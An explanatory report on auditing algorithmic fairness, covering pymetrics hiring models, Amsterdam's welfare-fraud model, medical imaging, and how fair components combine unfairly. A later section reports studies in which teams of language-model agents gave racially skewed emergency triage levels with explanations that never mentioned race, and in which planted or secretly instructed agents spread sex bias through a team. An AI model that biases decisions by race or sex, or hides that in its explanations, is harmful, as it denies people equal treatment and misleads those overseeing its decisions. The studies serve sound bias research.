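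The model learned to tell the in group from the out group without using race or sex as inputs. A data scientist then used it to score the bias group and calculated the impact ratio for the group with the lowest pass rate. If the ratio was too low, pymetrics kept looking for another combination of game features that still predicted well. When no model was both accurate and fair enough, pymetrics could ask the employer to reconsider which staff should serve as examples. If that also failed, it did not launch a model.

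Suppose the insurer from the earlier sections has 60 good claims handlers play the games. The first model passes 55% of the white players in the bias group and 40% of the Black players, a ratio of 0.73. The data scientist tries other features and finds a model that passes 53% and 45%, a ratio of 0.85, so pymetrics can launch it. The method is practical because nobody needs to know the race of the insurer's staff or applicants, but this also makes the test depend entirely on the people in the bias group.

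### What the outside audit checked

Wilson and colleagues, computer scientists at Northeastern University, audited this process in summer 2020. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. The auditors received all the money before delivering their findings and kept the right to publish unfavorable results. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper, though it says they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

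The auditors read the source code and found that it calculated the four-fifths rule correctly. They also tried to trick the system into releasing a biased model by feeding it manipulated data about an employer's staff. Each time, the software either flagged the model or removed the bias. But nothing in the software, they found, stopped a data scientist from skipping the test and launching a model. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable. They concluded that the company had passed.

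The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. They also did not examine models customised for particular clients or whether the games predict job performance. Most importantly for applicants, they did not audit the yearly tests that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants after launch.

The auditors doubted that the bias group was typical of future applicants. Everyone in it had chosen to disclose their race and sex, and had previously applied to one of pymetrics's other clients. The auditors thought the yearly tests were a reasonable answer because pymetrics said it would retire any model that failed and train a replacement, but they had no other evidence that the company would do so.

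The company's written instructions for testing adverse impact were sound on one important point, which was to test each combination of position and location separately. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the fuller audit report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, quotes the instructions. The first step is to select only the data for one position and location, and the last is to repeat the procedure for every other combination.

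### Results for real applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics models scored between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from about 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Scores ranged between 0 and 1, with those above 0.5 meaning "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend". Some employers used finer bands, but the researchers applied the 0.5 threshold throughout, on pymetrics' advice. The company could not veto or edit the research.

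Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The other groups' ratios were also above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, using the stricter definition of adverse impact, which also requires statistical significance.

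| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The share of applications is larger than the share of positions because the affected positions attracted more applicants. About 40,000 applications from Black applicants and 115,000 from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact on their group. If both groups had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

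The figures were even larger for combinations of race and sex, which the audit had excluded. Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women. For Black men, the figure was 35.4%.

In a test of hundreds of positions, some will look unfair by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, they would have flagged 17.6% of positions for adverse impact on Black applicants and 8.5% for adverse impact on Asian applicants. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcing the law, since a regulator may investigate one employer instead of testing hundreds of positions.

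Missing data is a bigger problem. About 60% of applicants have no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, so the 10.62% covers 772 of the 1,746 positions. Even if none of the other 974 had an adverse impact on Black applicants, the figure for all positions would still be 4.7%. The researchers expect that they undercounted the affected applications, which seems right, because missing records can only lower the count. But the percentages could be too high or too low, since people who disclose their race may differ from those who don't.

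These results show that many models failed in use by the standard pymetrics had set for them, but the safeguard may still have helped. Nearly nine in ten of the tested positions had no detectable adverse impact on Black applicants, and nobody knows how many would have had one if pymetrics had never adjusted its models. A summary by the same researchers, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), goes too far in saying that the tools "increase racial bias", because the study did not compare them with how the same employers would otherwise have screened applicants. The study also has no data on job performance or job offers, so it can't show whether the gaps were justified or whether recruiters widened them.

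### How pooling hides a gap

Pooling can make opposite gaps cancel out. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Warehouse job | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, yet the pooled figures show perfect parity. If the finance job pays twice as much, group B is worse off.

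Pymetrics's good pooled figures probably owe more to many positions with small gaps diluting the large gaps in others than to opposite gaps cancelling out, because only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. For example, suppose 55% of both groups are recommended for each of nine jobs, but 60% of group A and 30% of group B are recommended for a tenth. If every job has the same number of applicants from each group, the pooled rates are 55.5% and 52.5%, so the pooled ratio is 0.95 even though the tenth job's ratio is 0.5.

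Grouping results for similar jobs can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. Among management positions, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but five of the 34 positions tested had an adverse impact on them. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors and regulators to test each position separately, which the official example for New York's audit law does not do.

As with finer racial categories, a single position may attract too few Black applicants to show whether a low ratio is due to chance. A vendor with hundreds of clients can keep the applicants for each position separate and still get better evidence by counting how many positions have low ratios and comparing that number with what chance would produce.

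### Possible causes

The study does not establish why models that passed the company's test later produced adverse impact. The explanations that follow are hypotheses.

The applicants for a particular job may have differed from the bias group, which contained people who had applied for many kinds of work in many places. A vacancy for software developers in one city attracts a much narrower set of people. If the Black and white applicants for that job differ from each other in ways that Black and white players in general do not, a model could pass the test and still produce a gap between them. The auditors raised this doubt in 2020.

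The employer's staff may also have differed from its applicants. If most of the insurer's 60 claims handlers come from similar backgrounds, they may share habits of play unrelated to handling claims. The model would then favour applicants with the same habits. The bias test should detect some of this, but only if the habits also differ between racial groups within the bias group.

Retraining until a model passes could have contributed. A data scientist who tries many models on the same bias group will sometimes keep one that passed partly by luck. With 10,000 players divided equally among five racial groups, chance typically moves the ratio by about 0.03, so a model with a true ratio of 0.78 could pass. Such luck could explain ratios just below 0.8, but not very low ones.

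Some models may not have gone through the standard process at all. Clients could ask for changes to the adverse impact test, and the auditors did not examine customised models. The study also does not report how often pymetrics's yearly tests led it to retire a model, so the company may have caught and replaced some of the 82 later.

### Rejection from every position

When many employers buy from one vendor, they may also all reject the same people, whatever their race. Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms an "algorithmic monoculture".

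Pymetrics made this likely by reusing people's game results. The company kept each person's results for 330 days and used them for every new application, so one poor performance could affect nearly a year of job-hunting. In addition, 42 models scored applicants for positions at more than one company. The few people who applied to two companies that shared a model got the same score at both.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The models turned down 41.8% of applicants on average, so if the four decisions had been independent, only about 3% (0.418⁴) would have received none. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. But only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so that 4% is about 21 people. Bommasani and colleagues calculated this more carefully, using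 each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found more repeated rejection than independence would predict.

They compared this with an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection there was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. For example, 28.9% of the fictitious people with four applications heard from no employer, compared with a predicted 33.3%.

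The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his co-authors made their fictitious applicants equally appealing, while real applicants vary. Twenty unconnected employers would probably all reject someone badly suited to the work, and this alone would produce more repeated rejection than chance. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. Their data show that some people were repeatedly rejected, but not how much of this came from employers sharing a vendor.

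The researchers also asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants on 495 models, whether or not the person had applied for those jobs. Of the 939 people with usable results, none failed every model, and the least successful passed 52. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers then limited each person to jobs that shared applicants with those the person had applied for. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent. Getting an interview would take more applications, because a recommendation only gets an application considered.

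### A defence of shared algorithms

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that sharing an algorithm doesn't leave more people without work. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and both use an algorithm that ranks Ann first, Ben second and Cal third. The first firm hires Ann, so the second hires Ben, and Cal is left without a job. If the firms used different algorithms, someone other than Cal might be left without a job, but it would still be one person, because there are two jobs and three candidates.

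They think people get the opposite impression by imagining that each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Under that assumption, different algorithms would get more people hired, but only because the example includes more jobs.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that using 90 different algorithms instead of one may not protect a group from being shut out, even if the 90 are unlikely to share a bias against it, because people can lose out without coming last in anyone's ranking. A candidate whom every firm ranks second will get no job if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan show that if nothing is known about the algorithms, a group is equally likely to be shut out under one algorithm as under many. Sharing one is riskier if the available algorithms are known to be extremely biased against one group or another, but using many is riskier if none has such an extreme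 bias.

The argument applies only partly to pymetrics. Hedden and Raghavan assume that algorithms rank all the candidates and do all the hiring, but pymetrics models screened applicants against a threshold. In their example, the second firm hires Ben after Ann has gone, whereas a pymetrics applicant who scores below 0.5 doesn't move up when a stronger applicant takes another job. The employers presumably still filled their vacancies, so the claim about the total number of jobs may well hold, but the people turned down everywhere still bear a burden that others don't.

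Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who co-wrote the pymetrics study, focuses on that harm. She argues that the people shut out could reasonably object to the arrangement if an alternative that added little burden would shut out fewer people, and she suggests adding some randomness to screening. Hedden and Raghavan concede that getting past the screen can bring encouragement or interview practice, but they think it is often worth little if it doesn't lead to a job.

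They take another objection more seriously. Several independent algorithms make different mistakes, so together they can pick out good candidates better than one equally accurate algorithm used everywhere. A shared algorithm that averaged the scores of many others could keep this advantage, but they aren't sure anyone could build one in practice.

They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. The pymetrics study gives this some support, since one company's records let researchers examine 156 employers. But this defence does not address the racial gaps, which depend on what the models did at each position, not on how many employers shared a vendor.

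### Amsterdam's welfare check

pymetrics and its clients each lacked some of the facts about how the models were used. The city of Amsterdam had no such problem with Smart Check, a model it developed itself to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers had been making this first selection. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. An investigation can delay payments, and investigators may demand bank records or visit a home unannounced.

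The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. It was a type of model that is fairly easy to interpret. The city also consulted outside experts and assessed the effect on human rights. A council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, but still opposed the project.

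Before relying on the model, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
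| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the fourth is worse for Dutch applicants. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

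The city then reweighted the training data, using a method similar to the one described earlier. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose past applications had warranted investigation, and more to Western ones. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly vanished. The gap between parents and other applicants widened, but the city had not tested for that.

In 2023 Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications in a pilot with real consequences. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right cases.

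Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. Over half the cases in the training data warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of people flagged, but it might not have corrected the reversed bias, which nobody has fully explained. The reweighing may have suited the earlier applicants but overcorrected for the new ones. Or investigators may have judged cases differently, since the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

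The city's own account is more favourable. The city reports on its openresearch.amsterdam project page that the model performed better than the old method in the final evaluation and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This conflicts with the journalists' account of the model's performance, and the published descriptions also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications alongside the model. The journalists' account is easier to check because they published the figures behind their analysis, but the city had produced those figures and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

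The accounts are easier to reconcile on bias. If half the applicants in the pilot were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would fall just short of statistical significance. The pilot was therefore probably too small to establish a new bias against women, but it gave the city good reason to stop trusting its earlier result.

The responsible city official stopped the project in November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year of testing, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. Ending the pilot protected applicants from a doubtful model but returned them to caseworkers whom the city had also found to be biased. On its *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city now lists Smart Check as out of use, but still describes the model as treating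 groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. That finding dates from before the pilot.

Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination can only really be determined after it has occurred. Amsterdam's first trial is a partial exception, because it exposed a bias before it harmed anyone. But the city seems to have checked the reweighed model on the same applications that had revealed the original bias. A second trial without consequences, on new applications, might have shown the reversal before the model sent anyone to an investigator.

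### Medical images from a new hospital

Hospitals face distribution shift when they buy a model trained on another hospital's patients. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang and co-authors trained many models on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on collections from elsewhere. Models that were more accurate on the original data were generally more accurate on the new data too, but fairness carried over less reliably. For fluid around the lungs, models with smaller gaps between age groups on the original data also had smaller gaps on the new data, with a correlation of 0.98. Across other conditions and groups, there was no consistent relationship.

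A hospital that confirms a model is still accurate for its patients overall could easily be misled into assuming that the published fairness results still apply.

A gap between groups can open even if the model works as before. Suppose a model detects a disease in 90% of younger patients who have it and 80% of older ones, regardless of race. At the first hospital, half the sick patients in each racial group are young, so the model detects 85% of cases in both. At the second hospital, 80% of the sick patients in group A are young, but 20% of those in group B are. The model detects 88% of cases in group A there and 82% in group B.

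To close this gap, the developer would need to improve detection in older patients. That would do little good if the cause were instead a new scanner that produces darker images. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) argue that any remedy depends on the kind of shift, and they propose statistical tests to identify it. For example, an investigator can compare images of patients with the same age and diagnosis at both hospitals. If the images look alike, the difference probably lies in the mix of patients, and if they don't, something about the images has changed too. The shifts in the two medical applications they studied were more complex than researchers often assume, so correcting for a single cause may not be enough.

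*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of a general hospital that adopts a system from a children's hospital. Adults differ from children in anatomy and in how common each disease is, so the general hospital needs a new fairness audit. To measure error rates, it must know which patients were really ill. Expert labels are expensive, and a hospital about to adopt a system usually has none for its own images. It would first have to pay doctors to label a sample with enough patients from each group to compare error rates.

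## Do fair components make a fair system?

A tool may stay fair when the people it assesses change, but it is usually only one step in a decision. Suppose the insurer buys a CV screen from one firm and a scored video interview from another, and 1,000 people from each of two groups apply.

| Step | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio at this step | Impact ratio since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
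| CV screen | 600 of 1,000 | 510 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Video interview | 240 of 600 | 173 of 510 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Two products that each have a selection-rate ratio of 0.85 satisfy the four-fifths rule separately but fail it when used in sequence, because the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. A third step with the same ratio would lower it to 0.61.

The ratios multiply because the interview's ratio covers only people who passed the CV screen. A vendor's own test usually covers other people, as pymetrics's did, and is then much weaker evidence about the combination. Suppose each product, tested separately on all 2,000 applicants, passes 600 from group A and 510 from group B. If both products pass the same people, the overall ratio stays at 0.85. But if they pass the same 600 people from group A and mostly different people from group B, as few as 20 from group B might pass both, which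 would make the overall ratio 0.03.

In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) prove a similar multiplication rule for equal opportunity, which compares only qualified people. The rule holds only if the first step's fairness is measured among people who would do the job well, not among people with good CVs. A capable applicant who had no help writing a CV may look unqualified on paper, so a screen can be fair to everyone with a good CV and still be unfair to good workers.

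A later step can sometimes make up for an earlier one. In Bower's example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, all equally qualified, compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. Tripling the minority applicants' relative chances raises their expected number of hires from 0.2 to 0.5, whether the company does it at the interview stage or the hiring stage. But if the company interviews only one or two minority applicants, it can do little to correct for that at the hiring stage.

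### Fair parts that combine unfairly

Decisions made for different purposes can also interfere with each other. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example from online advertising. A firm advertising jobs and a firm selling household goods compete for the only advertising slot on a web page. The household goods firm pays more, so its advertisement appears whenever both firms bid.

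chance of seeing the job advertisement = chance that the jobs firm bids × (1 − chance that the household goods firm bids)

Suppose a man and a woman have the same qualifications, and the jobs firm bids for each of them half the time. The household goods firm bids 20% of the time for the man and 80% for the woman, because she is more likely to buy. He sees the job advertisement 40% of the time and she sees it 10%. Yet each firm meets the standard of individual fairness, which requires similar chances for people who are similar for the relevant purpose. An auditor who examined only the jobs firm would find nothing wrong.

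Dwork and Ilvento prove that for almost any two tasks, some pair of fair decision rules will combine unfairly, whatever method settles the competition between the tasks. Their theorem doesn't show how common such pairs are, but they cite research by Lambrecht and Tucker in which advertising intended to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers wanted the same people's attention.

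The jobs firm could bid more for women until men and women saw its advertisement equally often, but mothers may still miss out. If the household goods firm bids most for new mothers, the extra job advertisements will go to other women. The figures for men and women will match, and the jobs firm may not be allowed to collect the data on who has children that would show this.

Unfairness can also arise because a person's result depends on who else is left. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Suppose two equally able people are equally likely to be hired, but the company always puts one of them in a team with a much stronger performer. The hiring and the promotion rule both look fair, but only the other person has a realistic chance of promotion. Dwork and colleagues show that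 when people drop out between stages like this, two stages are enough to produce any degree of unfairness, and a naive audit won't find it. Whoever designs one stage therefore has to consider the others.

### When combining is safe

For the competing advertisements, Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing a firm at random before anyone bids, then letting only that firm decide whether to advertise. If the jobs firm is chosen half the time, the man and the woman each see its advertisement 25% of the time. The firms don't have to cooperate, but the space stays empty whenever the chosen firm doesn't bid.

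Random order solves a related problem in hiring. An employer that considers candidates as they apply, and stops when the vacancies are full, favours people who heard about the job early, often through friends at the company. Shuffling the full list of applicants before considering any of them removes this advantage. If the employer doesn't know how many people will apply and can't control the order, no method guarantees fairness.

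The conditions are stricter when one success is enough, as with university admission. Suppose two students' qualifications justify a difference of at most 10 percentage points in their chances, and every university admits one with a probability of 30% and the other with 20%. If both apply to two universities, their chances of at least one offer are 51% and 36%, a difference of 15 points. Adding another fair university keeps the system fair if the existing universities are fair in combination and every student has at least an even chance of an offer both from that group and from the new university, but few job applicants have chances that high.

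Making one component fairer can still make the whole system fairer. Wang, Thain and colleagues found this in recommender systems with several components (*Practical Compositional Fairness*, 2019), according to the 2023 thesis *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*. Dwork and Ilvento show that carefully combined unfair parts can make a fair system, so testing one component can't establish whether the whole system is fair or unfair.

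### Models that outvote each other's bias

An ensemble is a group of models that predict the same thing and combine their predictions, for example by voting. For *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (2022), Gohar, Biswas and Rajan collected 168 ensembles from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code, and tested them on four datasets. They found that developers can make an ensemble fairer through its design, without any bias mitigation.

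One ensemble used four models to predict who had a high income. When it averaged their probabilities, the share of people predicted to have a high income was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men. When each model had one vote, the gap was 7 points. One model was less fair than the others, and it pulled the average strongly towards its own prediction because it gave only probabilities of 0 or 1. In a vote, the other three could overrule it.

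Combining fair models doesn't guarantee a fair ensemble. In an ensemble for judging credit, removing two models that were individually fair reduced the gap between men and women from 20.3 to 14.8 points.

### Five agents and one emergency patient

Developers now build teams of AI agents, in which several language models discuss a case before the team gives an answer. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion removes racial bias. They wrote short descriptions of 120 recorded emergency department visits, each in versions that differed only in the patient's race.

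Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The agents first answered independently, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading other agents' answers. A final call to the model turned the five answers into the team's decision. The main outcome was the triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers tested five models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) and four communication patterns, in which agents read everyone's answers, read those of two neighbours in a ring, read only the previous agent's in a chain, or communicated through a central agent.

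In all 20 combinations, the team's decisions were on average more urgent for Black patients than for otherwise identical white patients, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level. With Qwen3 agents that all read each other's answers, for example, both versions of the patient got the same level in 331 of 360 pairs. The Black version got the more urgent level in 23 pairs and the white version in six.

The gap is small compared with the models' ordinary errors. Where the cases had a recorded triage level for comparison, the models' independent answers were wrong by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average. But the gap's direction was consistent, as the researchers ran each combination three times and none of the 60 runs favoured white patients on average. Accuracy was almost the same for both versions, so an audit that compared only accuracy would have missed the gap.

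Wang and colleagues consider the extra urgency harmful, even though it favours a disadvantaged group, because it makes care depend on a label and emergency departments have limited capacity. These were simulations on recorded cases from one source and affected no patient's care.

### Why the agents couldn't see the gap

One case concerned a 47-year-old man with a fever two days after a medical procedure and a history of cardiac arrest. The five Qwen3 agents gave these triage levels:

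| Stage | White version | Black version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| After one round of discussion | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Team's decision | 3 | 2 |

Each discussion included only one version of the patient, so no agent could compare the two, and either level looked defensible on its own. Only two agents initially gave the Black version the same level that the white version received. They were in the minority in their discussion and changed their answers as the group reached agreement, so the two versions ended up with different levels.

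The agents' explanations didn't reveal the gap either. In a repeat of the experiment in which two of the models were asked for reasons, 62 of 720 pairs ended in different triage levels. None of the 1,983 explanations for those pairs mentioned race.

An auditor can find the gap with a counterfactual test of the whole team, running it once on each version of a case and comparing the final decisions. Wang and colleagues warn that testing each model separately can't certify that a team is fair. For race, though, a counterfactual test of one model would have been enough to raise concern, because changing the race changed the models' independent triage decisions in 6% to 11% of cases, mostly in the same direction as the teams' decisions.

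The researchers have less evidence for a bias that appears only when agents work together. Working alone, Qwen3 showed no gap between men and women in ordering scans. A gap in favour of men appeared during discussions through a central agent, then disappeared before the final decision. This finding rests on ten cases, which the researchers chose because the gap had changed in them.

### Repairs that failed and repairs that worked

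The researchers first tried to correct the final step. They told the model to ignore race when combining the answers, and separately removed every mention of race from the text it received. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level, and some gaps grew. The agents' numbers were already biased. For the man with a fever, the final step would still have received five 2s for the Black version and five 3s for the white version.

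The researchers also warned every agent about stereotypes and told it to make the same decision for otherwise identical patients from different groups. This widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations, and in Phi-4's teams it more than doubled the average gap, from 0.033 to 0.078. The study doesn't establish why, but the warning may have led models that already favoured Black patients to compensate further.

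Wang and colleagues recommend a repair that gives each agent a different version of the patient: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated. The final step uses the version with no race stated. The table shows how far apart the agents that read the Black and white versions were after discussion, next to the original teams' gaps. The ranges cover the five models and ignore the direction of the gaps.

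| Communication pattern | Original gap in the team's decisions | Gap between agents in the mixed-version team |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.025–0.069 | 0.003–0.008 |
| Ring | 0.019–0.058 | 0–0.017 |
| Central agent | 0.025–0.050 | 0.003–0.039 |
| Chain | 0.039–0.064 | 0.042–0.138 |

The gap was 67% to 94% smaller when all participants read one another's answers. In the chain, where the five views were never combined, the gap grew for three of the five models.

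These percentages slightly misdescribe the benefit because they measure only how far the agents came to agree. A mixed-version team receives the same five descriptions whatever the patient's race, so its final decision can't systematically depend on the race label. Giving every agent the version without race is much simpler and also removes the gap, with about the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues say their method could still help when a description contains indirect clues to race that are hard to delete, but their experiment didn't test this because it added race as a single word.

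### A bias that every member shares

The results differ from Gohar and colleagues' mainly because of how similar the members were. Gohar and colleagues' ensembles could combine different types of models, so fairer models could sometimes outvote a biased one. Wang and colleagues' teams contained five copies of one model, all with the same bias, so there were no fairer models to outvote them. Discussion made some gaps worse but was not the main cause, since the gaps were about as large (0.025 to 0.061) when the researchers combined the five independent answers without discussion.

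Using different models in one team narrowed the gap somewhat. A team with one agent from each of the five model families had a gap of 0.017, smaller than that of any single-model team whose agents all read each other's answers. It still favoured the Black version in all three runs, because all five models favoured that version to begin with.

How far a planted bias spreads between agents can depend on how they share answers and which model they use. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced some agents' answers with sexist ones in teams of five that predicted income, reoffending or hospital readmission. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, one planted answer in a chain widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates by up to 70 percentage points. When all the agents read each other's answers, the largest increase was 25 points, with four planted answers.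 Most models were less susceptible, and some moved away from the planted bias.

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, seem to have found that dense communication has the opposite effect. Their agents divided probability among three people of different ages, sexes and races, for example to decide who should get priority for a transplant. In every communication pattern, the choices became more lopsided as the discussion went on, often most when the agents were fully connected. The two results are compatible if dense communication dilutes a bias held by one agent but reinforces one they all share.

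Li's results are weaker evidence of unfairness, however. The main measure shows how strongly a team of agents prefers one person, not which groups it favours. The final choices of one four-agent chain, counted across all 70 scenarios, did favour younger people, women and Black people. But the agents' published instructions were to consider race and gender. Most of the models were also old when the paper appeared.

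In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed agents to favour female or male students when predicting who would pass a course. They measured the resulting shift by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. In a three-agent team running on Gemini 3, instructing one agent at a time to favour female students produced shifts of 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008. Instructing all three produced a shift of 0.366, almost twice the sum of the separate shifts. In a simpler two-agent team, the shift from instructing both agents was smaller than the sum. GPT-5.4 was much less affected than Gemini 3.

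The three-agent team also included a conventional statistical model, which had not been instructed to favour female students. If this model agreed with the language model's prediction, the team used the statistical model's result. If not, another agent decided. When only the predicting agent had instructions to favour female students, the shift was on average 74% smaller than in the team without the statistical model. The reduction was smaller when the deciding agent was biased too.

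*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, concludes that evaluators should test the system instead of the individual agent. But a measure that compares groups on the system's final decisions can miss large changes. In one of Chataigner and colleagues' chains, running on Gemma-4-12B, a planted answer changed up to 20% of the final decisions, but the gap between men and women barely changed because the changes offset each other or affected both groups alike. An auditor would have to compare the decisions case by case to notice these changes.

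## Do people who use AI advice correct or widen disparities?

In many organisations, a person makes the final decision and can follow the software's advice or override it. Suppose a court uses a tool that recommends release before trial for 70% of the defendants in each of two groups. The judges override 10% of those recommendations in group A and 20% in group B, and they also detain everyone the tool did not recommend for release.

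share released = share recommended for release × (1 − override rate)

The court releases 63% of group A and 56% of group B, although the advice was equal. The ratio of the two rates is 0.89, which would pass a four-fifths test. But the court detains 44% of group B and 37% of group A, so a defendant from group B is about a fifth more likely to wait for trial in jail.

Judges can also close a gap by overriding the tool. Suppose it recommends release for 70% of group A and 60% of group B. If judges override it only for a quarter of the group B defendants it recommends detaining, they release 70% of both groups. Whether this corrects a bias in the tool or introduces a new one depends on how those additional defendants behave after release, which release rates don't measure.

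### Judges and risk scores

Some of the earliest evidence comes from courts. As mentioned earlier, Stevenson traced the racial gap that followed Kentucky's bail risk scores to differences between counties. According to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022), Albright (2019) found another cause: judges responded to the scores differently depending on the defendant's race, which widened the racial gap in how often they released people without requiring money. On either explanation, the gap came from how judges used the scores.

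Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite two studies with different results. Stevenson and Doleac (2021) found no evidence that risk scores affected racial disparities in Virginia felony sentencing. Howell and co-authors (2021) found that racial disparities in small-business lending were smaller when lenders automated more of the process. Human discretion can evidently add to a disparity, but the Virginia result suggests it doesn't always.

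### Doctors with a fair classifier

The clearest case of fair advice with an unequal effect comes from dermatology. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians. The doctors looked at photographs of skin diseases and listed up to three possible diagnoses for each. They then saw a suggestion from an image classifier and could make it their first choice, add it to their list or ignore it.

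The classifier was right 47% of the time, and its accuracy was very similar across skin tones. To study how doctors might use a better system, the researchers instead gave some of them a version whose accuracy they had raised to 84% by replacing many of its errors with the correct answer.

Without advice, the dermatologists listed the right disease for 38% of the images and the primary-care physicians for 19%. Both were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. For the eight main diseases in the experiment, advice from the ordinary classifier raised the share of correct first choices from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care physicians. But it widened the gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points among the primary-care physicians. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists.

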